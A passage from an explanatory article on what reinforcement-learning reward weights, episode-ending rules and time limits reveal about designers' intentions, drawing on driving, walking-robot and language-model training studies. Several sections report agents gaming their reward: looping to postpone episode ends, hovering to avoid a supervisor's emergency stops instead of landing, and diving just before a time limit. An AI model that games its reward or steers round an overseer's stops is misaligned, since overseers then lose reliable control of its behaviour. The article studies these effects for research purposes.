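| Intersection (2018) | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Crowded street (2019) | 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) at v m/s | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

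(For the crash on the crowded street, the study prints −515.71, but its own formula gives −2,342, which is also the figure that fits its final result.)

Seven of the nine reward functions give a higher return for crashing halfway through a drive than for staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by the standards of real roads. The other two give a lower return for crashing than for parking, but the intersection reward still makes driving worthwhile at one crash every 0.11 km, and the crowded-street reward at one every 1.02 km. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving earns more than staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, according to the researchers' rough estimate.

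The roundabout, highway and intersection rewards all subtract 10 for a collision, but the size of that penalty relative to the other rewards differs. On the roundabout, a car at the best speed earns 4.9 every tenth of a second, so it makes up for a collision in about 0.2 seconds. At the intersection, a full crossing earns 1, and a waiting car loses 0.01 per step, which adds up to 1 over the 20-second limit. Without that waiting penalty, the same collision penalty would require 0.26 km per crash instead of 0.11, so an observer needs the time limit as well as the weights to interpret it.

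Comparisons within a single term are safer to interpret. The city-streets reward subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else, such as a tree. The designers probably compared one kind of collision with another when they chose these numbers, so it seems fair to infer that they minded hitting people more than trees. The same reward subtracts 100 for every tenth of a second that the car overlaps the pavement. The designers may never have compared this penalty with the one for hitting a pedestrian, so it would be rash to infer that they thought a brief touch of the pavement was just as bad.

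The form of a penalty can reveal what its designers believed even if its scale is arbitrary. The crowded-street penalty grows with the square of the car's speed, as kinetic energy does, so its designers evidently thought fast collisions were much worse than slow ones. Because of the 0.5 in the formula, even a collision at almost zero speed incurs a penalty of 500.

Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the driving rewards they reviewed add the terms together without separate weights. They note that a hand-picked collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends heavily on the size of the other terms. Nine of the publications left out passenger comfort. The review also describes *lexicographic ordering*, in which the program considers the goals strictly in order of importance, so designers don't have to decide how much of one goal to trade for another. The ordering would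 show how designers ranked safety and comfort, but not how much comfort they would give up for a little more safety.

### Whether a mild penalty shows low concern

The seven research teams surely did not prefer crashes to parked cars. Knox and colleagues discuss another explanation for the mild penalties, which is that a harsh one can stop an untrained program from learning to drive. Early in training, the car crashes on most trips. If the penalty is large enough, the program correctly learns that, at its current skill, staying parked earns more reward than driving, so it never gets the practice it needs. A mild penalty would then be evidence of what made training work, but poor evidence of how much the designer minds a crash.

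In the earlier example, with a crash penalty of 5, a beginner that completes half its trips averages 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 per trip and earns more by parking. With a penalty of 0.5 it averages 0.25, so it drives. On this explanation, the belief that the weight reveals is about the learner. A designer who picks 0.5 so that driving earns more than parking from the start must expect the beginner to complete more than one trip in three.

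Agents do freeze in practice. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), in which simulated drivers learn by practising with one another, describes agents that respond to a collision penalty by staying on the road without heading for their goals. Its remedy is to give agents enough positive reward early on, and enough random exploration to find it.

Other researchers have kept a severe collision penalty and changed the learning method. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the same collision formula as the crowded-street reward and subtracts 4 for each step at a standstill. The penalty for a collision at the top speed of 6 m/s is 36,500, the same as for standing still for 9,125 steps. Values that jump so sharply near a collision are hard to learn, so the researchers had the program learn collision risk separately from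 everything else and then combined the two estimates.

Knox and colleagues suggest two more remedies. A designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The need to keep a beginner moving explains why a team might start with a mild penalty, but not why it would keep one to the end, because a weight that suits a beginner is too lenient for a finished driver. None of the eight closely examined papers with shaping terms explicitly separated those terms from the reward for the task itself, so a reader can't tell which weights were only training aids.

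Some designers do intend their weights to show how important each term is. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) combines penalties for collisions, for straying from the desired speed, and for unnecessary lane changes and accelerations, and states that the choice of weights "defines the importance of each penalty function". Readers therefore have better grounds for interpreting these weights as the designers' priorities.

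If severe penalties make training harder, a severe penalty is stronger evidence of how much a designer cares about crashes than a mild one is. In an invented example, an observer thinks a designer is equally likely to care a great deal about crashes or only a little. Of the designers who care a great deal, 80% still choose a mild penalty to help training, and 95% of those who care little choose one too. A mild penalty then raises the chance that the designer cares little from 50% to only 54%, a gain of about 0.005 bits of information. A severe penalty raises the chance that she cares a great deal from 50% to 80%, a gain of 0.28 bits. The imbalance holds whenever most designers of both kinds choose mild penalties.

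Some recent systems have no single weight to interpret. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives an agent a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches and a penalty of C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, with C drawn at random between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s, a collision can therefore cancel the reward from anywhere between zero and eight waypoints. The formula still shows that the designers thought faster collisions were worse, but the relative weight of collisions and waypoints in any one draw is random.

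*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also gives each agent random reward weights during training, then uses one fixed set of weights to run the trained system. The fixed weights are probably a better guide to what the designers want, since they don't have to keep an agent moving early in training.

### How experts choose the numbers

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had designed their driving rewards by trial and error, starting from a weighted sum of terms. The practice extends well beyond driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% reported designing their latest reward by trial and error.

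The same researchers then watched 30 people, most of them doctoral students, design a reward for a small grid world. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent scores a point for every step on which it is not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

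The score would have worked as a reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants shaped their rewards. The score does not depend on thirst, so a reward that is higher for a hungry agent when it has drunk suggests that its designer knew the agent must drink before it can eat.

The sizes of the numbers were a poorer guide. Most participants (83%) weighed how good each situation was in itself, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over an episode. One participant thought it better for the agent to be free of thirst than free of hunger, and chose these values:

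| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Fed | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. Someone who took the reward literally would conclude that the participant wanted an agent that drinks and never eats. The numbers accurately recorded how this person ranked the situations, but the learning algorithm treated them as amounts to add up. Another participant ranked the best and worst situations carefully and then gave one of the others "some arbitrary small value". Just over half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

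Tuning also fits a reward to the learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards on one algorithm with different discount factors and learning rates, and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. The rankings under different settings barely correlated, with rank correlations from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. When they compared algorithms, one reward led to a total score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

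The participants' own choices showed the same problem. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had passed over an earlier reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. A weight chosen this way therefore partly reflects the algorithm and its settings. A reader who doesn't know which ones the designer used may mistake their influence for a belief about the task.

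*Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* observes that designers also tend to judge a reward mainly by how well training turns out. This is the wrong test if they want the reward to express their values, because good training results may not match what people prefer. The paper proposes a coefficient that compares a person's ranking of possible behaviours with the ranking the reward produces. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a similar measure and warns that it can mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from what they really believe.

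Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. The first is tuning a separate shaping term, which is only a training aid. The second is when the designer learns something about what she wants from the agent's behaviour, for instance that she forgot to penalise sudden braking. A weight she changes for the second reason is good evidence of her values, but the published number doesn't show why she changed it, so an observer would need her notes or a history of the code to find out.

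### A reward table for a walking robot

Reward functions for legged robots have some of the longest lists of terms. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) lists all nine terms that are added up in its reward. The team trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in simulation to follow speed and heading commands over slopes, stairs and obstacles, then ran the policy on the real robot. The weights below are rates per second, and a minus sign marks a penalty.

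| Term | Weight | What an observer might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Match the commanded speed along the ground | 1 | This is the main task |
| Match the commanded turning speed | 0.5 | Turning correctly matters half as much |
| Vertical speed of the body, squared | −4 | The body should not bounce |
| Roll and pitch speed, squared | −0.05 | The body should stay steady |
| Joint speeds and accelerations, squared | −0.001 | Limbs should move smoothly |
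| Joint torques, squared | −0.00002 | Motors should not strain |
| Changes in joint targets, squared | −0.25 | Commands to the motors should not jump |
| Collisions, per contact | −0.001 | Knees and shanks should not hit things |
| Time each foot spends in the air, minus 0.5 s | 2 | Steps should be long |

The weights can't be compared directly because they multiply quantities with different units. The torque penalty can be large despite its small weight, because torques are large numbers and the formula squares them. If the robot's twelve joints shared the load equally, the penalty would cancel the reward for perfectly matching the commanded speed at about 65 newton-metres per joint. The collision penalty is tiny. A robot that kept one knee against a step for a second would lose a thousandth of what it could earn in that time for matching the commanded speed. Rudin and colleagues handle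 the most serious contacts outside the table, by treating contact with the robot's body as a crash and resetting the robot.

The paper says the torque, joint and collision penalties produce a smoother, more natural motion, but the torque and joint weights would also fit an aim of protecting the motors. Comparing the weights across robots gives more information about the hardware. The researchers kept every reward weight when they added an arm that made ANYmal about 20% heavier, but reduced the torque penalty for the Unitree A1, which is a quarter as heavy and has differently arranged legs. The torque weight therefore depended partly on which robot they were training.

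Only the last term in the table directly rewards a style of walking, and the researchers say they added it because longer steps look better. A reward for success alone would not have revealed that preference. They left the choice of gait to the learner, which always settled on a trot. The table has no term for trotting, though someone watching the robot might conclude that its designers wanted it to trot. For Cassie, a two-legged robot, they found that they had to add a reward for standing on one foot before it would walk, so that term reflects something they learned during training.

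The vertical-speed penalty seems to assume fairly level ground, although the researchers used the same reward on every terrain. Their hardest stairs have steps 0.2 m high and 0.3 m deep, so a robot that climbs them at a forward speed of 0.75 m/s rises at 0.5 m/s. The penalty is 4 × 0.5² = 1 per second, which cancels the whole reward for matching a commanded speed of 0.75 m/s. If these were the only two terms, the robot would earn the most reward by climbing at a forward speed of about 0.46 m/s. The designers may have known this and accepted slower climbing, or they may have added the penalty to stop bouncing on flat ground without working out its effect on stairs.

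Nothing in the table concerns bystanders. Knox and colleagues cite a point from a 2016 AI safety paper by Amodei and others, that leaving an attribute out of a reward "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. This is accurate for the trained policy, since nothing in its reward would make it avoid a person's foot. But the omission is weak evidence that the designers were indifferent, because they trained the robot in a simulation without people, where even contacts between robots had no effect.

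Designers also adjust weights to correct faults they see during training. Rudin and colleagues report that early policies often dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low, and that they tuned the weights until the behaviour met their requirements. An observer who has only the final table can't tell which weights reflect the designers' initial beliefs about walking and which were set to correct such faults.

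### Format, language and length in language models

Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses rewards with fewer terms. In training for mathematics, the model writes out its working and an answer, and a program scores the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a system that rewarded correct answers and added a format reward for placing the working between a pair of markers, separate from the answer. It also required final answers to some mathematics problems in a fixed form, such as in a box, so that a program could find and check them. A human grader could find an answer anywhere on the page, so these requirements suggest an automatic grader.

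After seeing the model mix languages in its working, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the working that belong to the target language. Mixed languages in the working don't matter to a check of the final answer alone, so an observer could infer that the designers expected people to read the working. DeepSeek gave readability as its reason and reported that the term slightly lowered the model's performance. Keeping the term anyway strengthens the evidence. The designers added it directly to the accuracy reward, so if a correct answer scores 1, raising the share of target-language words from half to all adds 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer.

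Penalties for length suggest a limited budget. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes another reasoning model, which wrote several answers to each problem during training and was rewarded according to their relative lengths. The shortest answer gained 0.5 if it was correct and the longest lost 0.5, with the others in between. A wrong answer could lose reward for being long but gain nothing for being short, which shows that the developers wanted to save words without rewarding the model for giving up early. The paper gives two reasons for the penalty, the cost of computing long answers and people's dislike of needlessly long reasoning. An observer could not tell from the penalty alone which reason the developers had in mind. They also trained without the penalty at first because it could slow early learning, much as Knox and colleagues recommend for collision weights.

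A language model produces one token, a word or piece of a word, at each step. A penalty for each surplus token sets an exchange rate, as the step penalty did in the corridor. If a correct answer earns 1 and each surplus token loses 0.0003, about 3,333 surplus tokens cancel a correct answer. A hard limit on output length sets no such rate, because it doesn't reduce the reward until the model reaches it. In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck put the desired length in the prompt and penalised the model for missing it. The weight on that penalty shows how strictly the designers wanted the model to keep to the requested length, but whoever writes the prompt chooses the length.

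## Rules that end an episode on failure or success

A designer can discourage an outcome without assigning it a penalty, by ending the episode when it happens. Rudin and colleagues did this by treating contact with ANYmal's body as a crash. Such a rule need not appear among the reward terms, and the final reward can be 0. The rule still changes what the agent learns, because the agent collects no more reward once the episode ends.

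### How an ending acts as a reward or a penalty

Suppose an agent gets the same reward b on every step. If the episode never ends, its return is

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

Adding a constant b to the reward at every step adds b/(1 − γ) to the return of an episode that never ends, or 100b with γ = 0.99. If the episode ends, the agent gets 0 from then on, so a positive b gives it a reason to avoid the ending and a negative b gives it a reason to seek it. In a task with no endings, the constant would not change the best policy, because it would add 100b to every policy's return.

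Both effects appear in the corridor. Suppose the episode ends in success when the agent enters cell 4 and in failure when it bumps into the wall behind cell 0. Success gives a reward of 1, and the designer may add a constant to the reward at every step. The table lists the returns from cell 0 with γ = 0.99.

| Constant per step | Walk to the goal | Bump into the wall at once | Step back and forth for ever |
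|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 1.364 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.970 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.576 | −0.1 | −10 |

With a bonus of 0.1 per step, the best policy avoids both failure and success. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the best policy is to walk to the goal, but an agent early in training may first learn to bump into the wall. If it steps forward once and then moves at random, it reaches the goal before the wall only two times in five, and its average undiscounted return is −0.3. Bumping straight into the wall gives a higher return, −0.1.

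The middle row shows what a failure rule does when the only reward is for success. Without the rule, a bump would delay the goal by one step and lower the return by about 1%, from 0.970 to 0.961. With the rule, a bump lowers the return to 0, even though the designer never chose a penalty. The size of this loss doesn't show how bad she thinks a bump is, because it equals whatever the agent would otherwise have earned. An agent that has never reached the goal expects no reward from continuing, so ending the episode at the wall doesn't lower its expected return.

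*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that isolates the effect of the reward's sign. Each task has three states and lasts at most ten steps. The agent can move between the first two states until time runs out, or leave for the third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every reward is +1, so the agent should stay. In EarlyTerm−, every reward is −1, so it should leave at the first chance. Counting one reward per move, leaving at the first chance earns 2 in EarlyTerm+ and −2 in EarlyTerm−, while staying earns 10 and −10.

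Freire and colleagues tested three programmers' implementations of the same imitation-learning method, which trains an agent to copy an expert's demonstrations. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. The demonstrations were correct in both tasks, so the researchers attribute the failures to the sign of the reward that each implementation computes. They also tested a method that learns its reward by comparing clips of equal length. In these tasks, all such clips rank equally, so the method kept its random initial reward. Some runs matched the expert, while others did no better than chance.

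### Reading a limit from the endings

Failure rules often set a limit on something measurable, such as a robot's height or tilt. In Hopper, a standard test in which a simulated robot learns to hop forward, an episode ends if the robot gets into what Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call a "bad pose" in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. The limit shows which poses the designer regards as failures. An observer can estimate it by comparing the last states of episodes with states after which the episode continued.

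In a hypothetical example, a robot's episode ends when it leans by more than a set whole number of degrees. An observer thinks every limit from 1 to 64 is equally likely, so she has 6 bits of uncertainty. She sees one episode continue at a lean of 10 degrees and another end at 13. The limit must be 10, 11 or 12, so she has gained log₂(64/3), or about 4.4 bits. With only a success signal and no failure rule, both episodes would have continued and she would have gained no information.

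She learns much less from a robot that has finished training. If it never leans more than 5 degrees, she can rule out only the limits from 1 to 4, a gain of 0.09 bits. She learns most from the early episodes, when the robot still falls. Even those can be ambiguous, because a falling robot tilts and sinks at the same time, and she can't tell from one ending which limit it crossed.

A designer might also set the limit mainly to save computing time, since a fallen robot rarely gets up, rather than because the fall is dangerous.

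Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) describe how they chose their stopping limits in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, a study of agents that learn from a supervisor's emergency stop. In one test, Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to touch down safely. The researchers plotted the states that an expert policy passed through and set limits in regions it did not visit. One of these limits stopped the lander if it came down too fast near the ground. Someone who recovered the limits would therefore learn where the expert does not go.

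An agent trained only to avoid being stopped by its supervisor learned to stay away from the ground altogether instead of landing. Pronovost and colleagues explain this by asking how many policies never cause a stop. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the expert's, only the expert's policy qualifies, but if she stops only one bad action in one state, many policies do, and some of them are useless.

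In the corridor, an agent that always does the same thing in the same cell has two choices in each of four cells, so there are 16 possible policies. If every backward step ends the episode, only the policy that always steps forward avoids failure, and the termination rule alone gives 4 bits of information about what the agent should do. If only the bump behind cell 0 ends the episode, the agent must step forward in cell 0 but can do anything elsewhere. That leaves eight policies, so the rule gives only 1 bit. One of those policies moves forward from cell 0 and back from cell 1 forever, much as the lander hovers.

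Not all of those bits are excess information, however. With γ below 1, an observer who knows the layout and the bare success signal can already work out that forward is best. The strict rule adds only that the designer won't tolerate even a brief step back.

A limit can also produce behaviour that the expert never showed. As an experiment, the researchers tightened the descent limits until they overlapped with the expert's own speeds. One of their methods then learned to approach the landing area much more slowly than the expert and to circle round for a second attempt if the first failed. The tightened limit caused the slow landings, though an observer might take them as a sign that the designers preferred landing slowly.

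### Agents that learn from endings alone

If endings contain task information, an agent should be able to learn something from them even when its reward contains none. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues tested this on Hopper in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), and the result surprised them. They were studying adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's moves from the agent's. It gives each move a probability D of being the expert's, and a formula turns D into the agent's reward. Two common formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

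The researchers used the first formula but left the discriminator untrained, so it gave D = 0.5 for every move. The agent saw no demonstrations and got the same reward, 0.693, on every step. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained by directly copying the expert's actions. Because good and bad moves earned the same reward, the agent could learn only from when episodes ended. Hopper's own score includes a bonus for surviving each step, so a robot can earn part of the 1,000 by staying upright. The result is better evidence that the agent learned not to fall than that it learned to hop.

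In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) warn that the end-of-episode signal can often leak information about the true reward. Their example is Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They say that a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score, because the agent tries to make the episode last. To do that, it has to keep returning the ball, and the returned ball breaks bricks.

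A constant penalty has the same power when an episode can end only in success. Jena and colleagues set D to 0.5 in the second formula, which gives a reward of −0.693 on every step. They tested this in two grid worlds, one where the agent had to reach a green square and one where it first had to fetch a key and unlock a door. The agents learned to complete both tasks without demonstrations, since reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. The ending therefore acted as a success reward, and a designer who hid the reward but kept the ending would still reveal most of what the reward was meant to convey.

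These results depend on the designer matching the sign of the reward to the task. Kostrikov and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With the reward formula that is never negative, agents failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations, because finishing the task would have stopped them from collecting more reward.

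Jena and colleagues work out when this happens with an ideal discriminator, one that pays R for the expert's move and 0 for any other. An agent can copy the expert up to the last step and take R for finishing. Or it can put off finishing for ever by alternating wrong moves with right ones, which from that point is worth

γR/(1 − γ²)

This is more than R once γ exceeds about 0.618. At γ = 0.99 it is almost 50 times R.

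Negative rewards work badly when the agent can end the episode faster by not doing the task. In one grid world, the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red door is still closed. In another, the episode ends when the agent reaches either the goal or lava. Agents trained with negative rewards settled on poor policies in both worlds.

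An observer who finds a survival bonus together with a failure rule can infer that the designer expected staying alive to be most of the task. A step penalty with a success rule suggests that the designer expected the agent to be able to finish and wanted it to finish quickly. Either inference is weaker when the sign of the per-step reward comes from a formula in borrowed software, as it did in the implementations that Freire and colleagues compared. The person running the experiment may not have known that the formula favoured long or short episodes.

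Pronovost and colleagues found the effect in an experiment where the added reward was always 0. They started with a policy that already had some skill at Lunar Lander and used a method that adjusts the policy in response to rewards while keeping it close to the original. With no added reward, the policy should have stayed the same. But they counted each emergency stop as the end of the episode, and the agent learned to avoid the stops. Its success rate at landing collapsed. The researchers explain that an agent loses all its later reward terms when an episode ends, and that this loss outweighed the method's tendency to keep the policy close to the original. Simulated supervisors issued the stops, so the experiment doesn't show how consistently a person would press the button.

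### Estimating an overseer's hidden costs

In the examples so far, a fixed rule decides when an episode ends. When a person decides instead, they may tolerate several annoyances before stopping the episode, and may stop it some time after the worst one. This delay makes endings harder to interpret. When Pronovost and colleagues delayed each stop by 32 steps, the success rate of agents trained only to avoid stops fell from 62% to 1%.

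Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, built a model of such an overseer and showed how to estimate what bothers her from when she stops the agent. Their example is a passenger in a self-driving car. Every action in every state has a hidden cost to her, which may be negative if it pleases her. The costs add up to a running total C, and on each step she ends the ride with probability

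P = 1/(1 + e^(m − C))

Here m stands for her patience. The agent never sees the costs. It sees its ordinary rewards and learns that a ride has ended.

Rearranging the formula gives ln(P/(1 − P)) = C − m, so an observer who can estimate the chance of a stop can work out how much the passenger minds the events. Suppose m is 5 and the passenger minds each event of a certain kind by 2.

| Events so far | Chance of a stop on each step | ln(P/(1 − P)) |
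|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | −5 |
| 1 | 4.7% | −3 |
| 2 | 26.9% | −1 |
| 3 | 73.1% | 1 |

The last column rises by the hidden cost, 2, with each event. An observer can find this cost without knowing m, and she learns from the steps when the passenger did nothing as well as from the stops. This is why Tennenholtz and colleagues can prove a bound on the error for each state and action separately. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so halving it takes four times as many visits. It is much looser when stops are nearly certain or very rare, because an extra cost then barely changes the passenger's behaviour. In the table, the first event raises the chance of a stop by 4 percentage points and the third by 46, although the passenger minds them equally.

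The team turned the idea into a practical method that trains three neural networks to estimate the costs. The agent gets the estimated total as part of its state, and the method gives less weight to future rewards when a stop looks likely. They tested it in a driving game on an endless five-lane road. The agent earned rewards for overtaking, while a simulated passenger secretly disliked the coins that lay on the road. The method scored 8.7 on average over five runs, and the best alternative without cost estimates scored 5.9. (The paper's text calls this a doubling, but the figures give a gain of 47%.)

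They also asked five people to watch recorded driving and stop it when they felt "continual discomfort", then trained a model on the resulting 512 stops to act as the passenger. With this simulated passenger, the method scored 8.3, or 11.8 when it also subtracted the estimated costs from the reward. The best alternative scored 7.4. In simplified Atari games with invented dislikes, the gain ranged from large in Breakout (8.2 against 1.4) to almost nothing in Asterix (1.0 against 0.9).

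Higher scores show that the estimates were useful, but not that they were right. The simulated passenger in the coin game forgot anything older than 30 of the agent's decisions. When the researchers made the learner assume a memory half or twice as long, its scores changed little, so an observer could be wrong about how long the passenger remembers and not discover the error from the agent's performance. For the human stops, the true costs aren't known, so the estimates can't be checked against them. The researchers also say the main limitation of their model is its assumption that costs simply add up, since a passenger might, for example, mind two sharp turns in a row much more than two spread over an hour.

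Knowing the designer's purpose matters here too. If a passenger stopped the car because they had arrived early at the shops, the stop would count as evidence against whatever the car did last.

### Removing the information

The simplest way to keep an agent from learning from endings is to withhold the signal that an episode has ended. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tried this on Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a ball. The game still restarted after each round, but without the signal a standard method, A2C, fell from 0.996 to 0.0007 on a scale where a random player scores 0 and an ideal player scores 1.

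A2C seems to have needed regular boundaries for its value estimates rather than a designer's opinion of what counts as failure. In a third condition, Luo gave the learner an artificial end signal every 29 steps, whether or not it had caught the ball, and the score returned to 0.992. A2C also scored only 0.006 on a version of the game without restarts.

Masking made little difference in a simplified Breakout, where Luo tested Disco103, a learning rule discovered by computer search. Its reward rate fell by 0.0042, with an interval from 0.0011 to 0.0056, so the drop is probably real but small. These results don't show that Catch's endings contain more task information than Breakout's, because the two games were tested with different learners and the Breakout drop is in raw reward rather than on the scale from 0 to 1.

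Another remedy is to run every episode for the same length and give a penalty where the rule would have ended it. Researchers have done this when they wanted agents to learn only from people's choices between pairs of short clips, because the endings contained information about the task even when the agent could not see the reward. In simulated robot tasks, they replaced the endings with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which the agent had to learn about from the choices. In Atari games, they still restarted the game but did not tell the agent when it lost a life or the game ended.

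A penalty moves the designer's belief into the reward. Someone who reads the reward code still finds the limits, and now also a weight to compare with the other terms. That weight is hard to choose. When Tennenholtz and colleagues added a fixed penalty on top of each stop, a standard learner's score rose from 5.2 to 7.6 in Space Invaders but fell from 1.4 to 0.5 in Breakout, though the Breakout scores varied widely between runs.

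Designers can also keep the ending and change how the learner treats it. A critic normally moves its estimate for a state towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward and V(s′) is its estimate for the next state. At an ending it uses r alone, and the missing term makes the agent seek or avoid the ending. With a constant reward of 0.693 and γ = 0.99, the target drops from 69.3 to 0.693 on the last step. Pronovost and colleagues recommend keeping γV(s′) in the target after an emergency stop, so that the stop lowers the target only by the penalty the designer chose. But the agent never sees what would have happened after the stop, so its estimate for that state is a guess unless other episodes have passed through similar states and continued.

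Kostrikov and colleagues proposed learning the final state's reward instead of assuming that it is 0. Their method adds a marker to the state to show that the episode is over, and the discriminator uses the demonstrations to estimate how much an expert would want the episode to be over. With this change, the robot arm that had previously failed completely was able to learn its tasks quickly.

The weakness of this remedy is that every ending leads to the same final state. If the expert's episodes end when it reaches the goal, the learned reward for that state may be high however the agent got there. Jena and colleagues found that agents trained this way settled on poor policies in the grid worlds with lava and wrong doors. They prefer a formula that can be positive or negative, log D − log(1 − D), and prove that with an ideal discriminator it favours the expert's route over looping or quitting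 early. But a real discriminator takes time to train. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early on it can easily distinguish a beginner's moves from the expert's, so this formula gives mostly negative rewards and agents often learn to finish early instead of copying the expert.

A learner that gets no end signal and no penalty can still see the restart. Burda and colleagues removed the end signal from their experiments, in which agents were rewarded for reaching situations they could not predict. For these agents, dying only led back to the start of the game. They still learned to avoid it, because they had seen the start so often that they could predict it. In Breakout, for example, they kept the ball in play because losing the last life brings back the full wall of bricks.

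An observer can use the same clue. If an agent jumps from cell 3 of the corridor to cell 0, which is too far for a single step, something it did must have triggered a restart. By comparing the states just before such jumps with states where the agent carried on, she can recover the limits the designer set as well as she could from the end signal.

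## Time limits and discount factors

Some restarts happen because a time limit has run out, not because of anything in the state. A time limit and a discount factor both restrict how far ahead the agent has reason to look, and the designer must choose a number for each.

### What a time limit suggests about the task

The shortest path through the five-cell corridor takes four steps. If the designer stops every episode after eight, an agent can still finish after bumping into the wall four times, or after taking two steps backward and two forward to make up for them. This limit suggests that she expects a competent attempt to take at most about twice the minimum, an estimate that the success signal alone doesn't contain.

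A limit of eight steps suits a trained agent better than a beginner. An agent that picks its direction by coin toss has exactly a one in four chance of reaching the goal within eight steps. Each failure sends it back to cell 0, so its first success takes about 30 steps on average, compared with 20 if there were no limit. A designer who mainly wanted to help a beginner find this goal by chance would have let the episodes run longer.

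*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) describes a time limit that reflects an estimate of how long part of a task takes. In the task, a simulated ball pushes a cube to a target, the target moves, and the ball starts again, with no natural end. The researchers stopped training episodes after 50 steps, which they say was enough to reach one target in most cases. They used a limit because the reward had no shaping terms and frequent restarts showed the agent more varied situations. An observer could correctly infer from the limit how long they thought one push takes, but would be wrong to infer that they wanted the pushing to stop after 50 steps.

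Other limits carry little information about the task. Pardo and colleagues plot results for standard robot-control tasks, nearly all of which have a limit of 1,000 steps, whether the robot has to balance a pole or run. A number shared by such different tasks is probably a default. Pardo and colleagues cite the five-minute limit in Atari games as one that agents hardly ever reach.

### Agents with and without a clock

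Anyone who counts steps can find the limit quickly. Suppose one episode ends at step 8 in cell 0 and another ends at step 8 in cell 2, and the agent has passed through both cells before without trouble. A failure rule based on the cell can't explain these endings, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation as they repeat. If every step had a 1/8 chance of ending the episode, three episodes would all end on the same step only about once in 169 times. An observer who started with 32 equally likely limits, from 5 to 36 steps, would gain 5 bits of information by identifying the right one. She would learn nothing about the limit from a trained agent that always finishes in four steps, because all 32 limits allow that.

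An agent that can't count steps has a harder problem, because an episode may end in a given cell on one visit and not on another. Pardo and colleagues point out that such an agent can only treat timeouts as random, and that their apparent frequency depends on the agent's behaviour. If it stays in the starting state for a whole episode of T steps, the chance of a timeout there seems to be 1/T per step, but if it always leaves at once, the chance seems to be zero.

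In the corridor, this produces a false pattern. With a limit of eight steps, a coin-tossing agent times out after 7.5% of its moves from cell 0 but 13.5% of its moves from cell 2. The rates differ because many of its visits to cell 0 come early in the episode, when it can't time out. Without a clock, cell 2 would seem nearly twice as dangerous as cell 0, although the limit doesn't depend on the cell.

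For tasks that really do have a deadline, the researchers include the remaining time in the agent's input, which they call *time-awareness*. A two-state example shows why some tasks need it. The agent can stay in the first state for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1, but every later step in the second state carries a penalty of 1. The best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent without the remaining time in its input can't do this, so its best option is never to jump.

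A time-aware agent's behaviour can also reveal a deadline. In another of their tasks, a car is stuck in a queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but carries a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. With no time limit and no discounting, a car that always waits is certain to get there eventually, while one that always overtakes gets there about 35% of the time. With one place to go and one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%. The time-aware agent learned to adjust its risks to the time and distance left. It overtook because of the deadline and because a crash and a late arrival both earn nothing, but someone who saw it overtake might conclude that the designers liked bold driving.

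A time-aware Hopper, a simulated robot that learns to hop, dived forward just before its 300 steps ran out, a behavior Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The dive gained it some distance, and the fall that followed carried no penalty.

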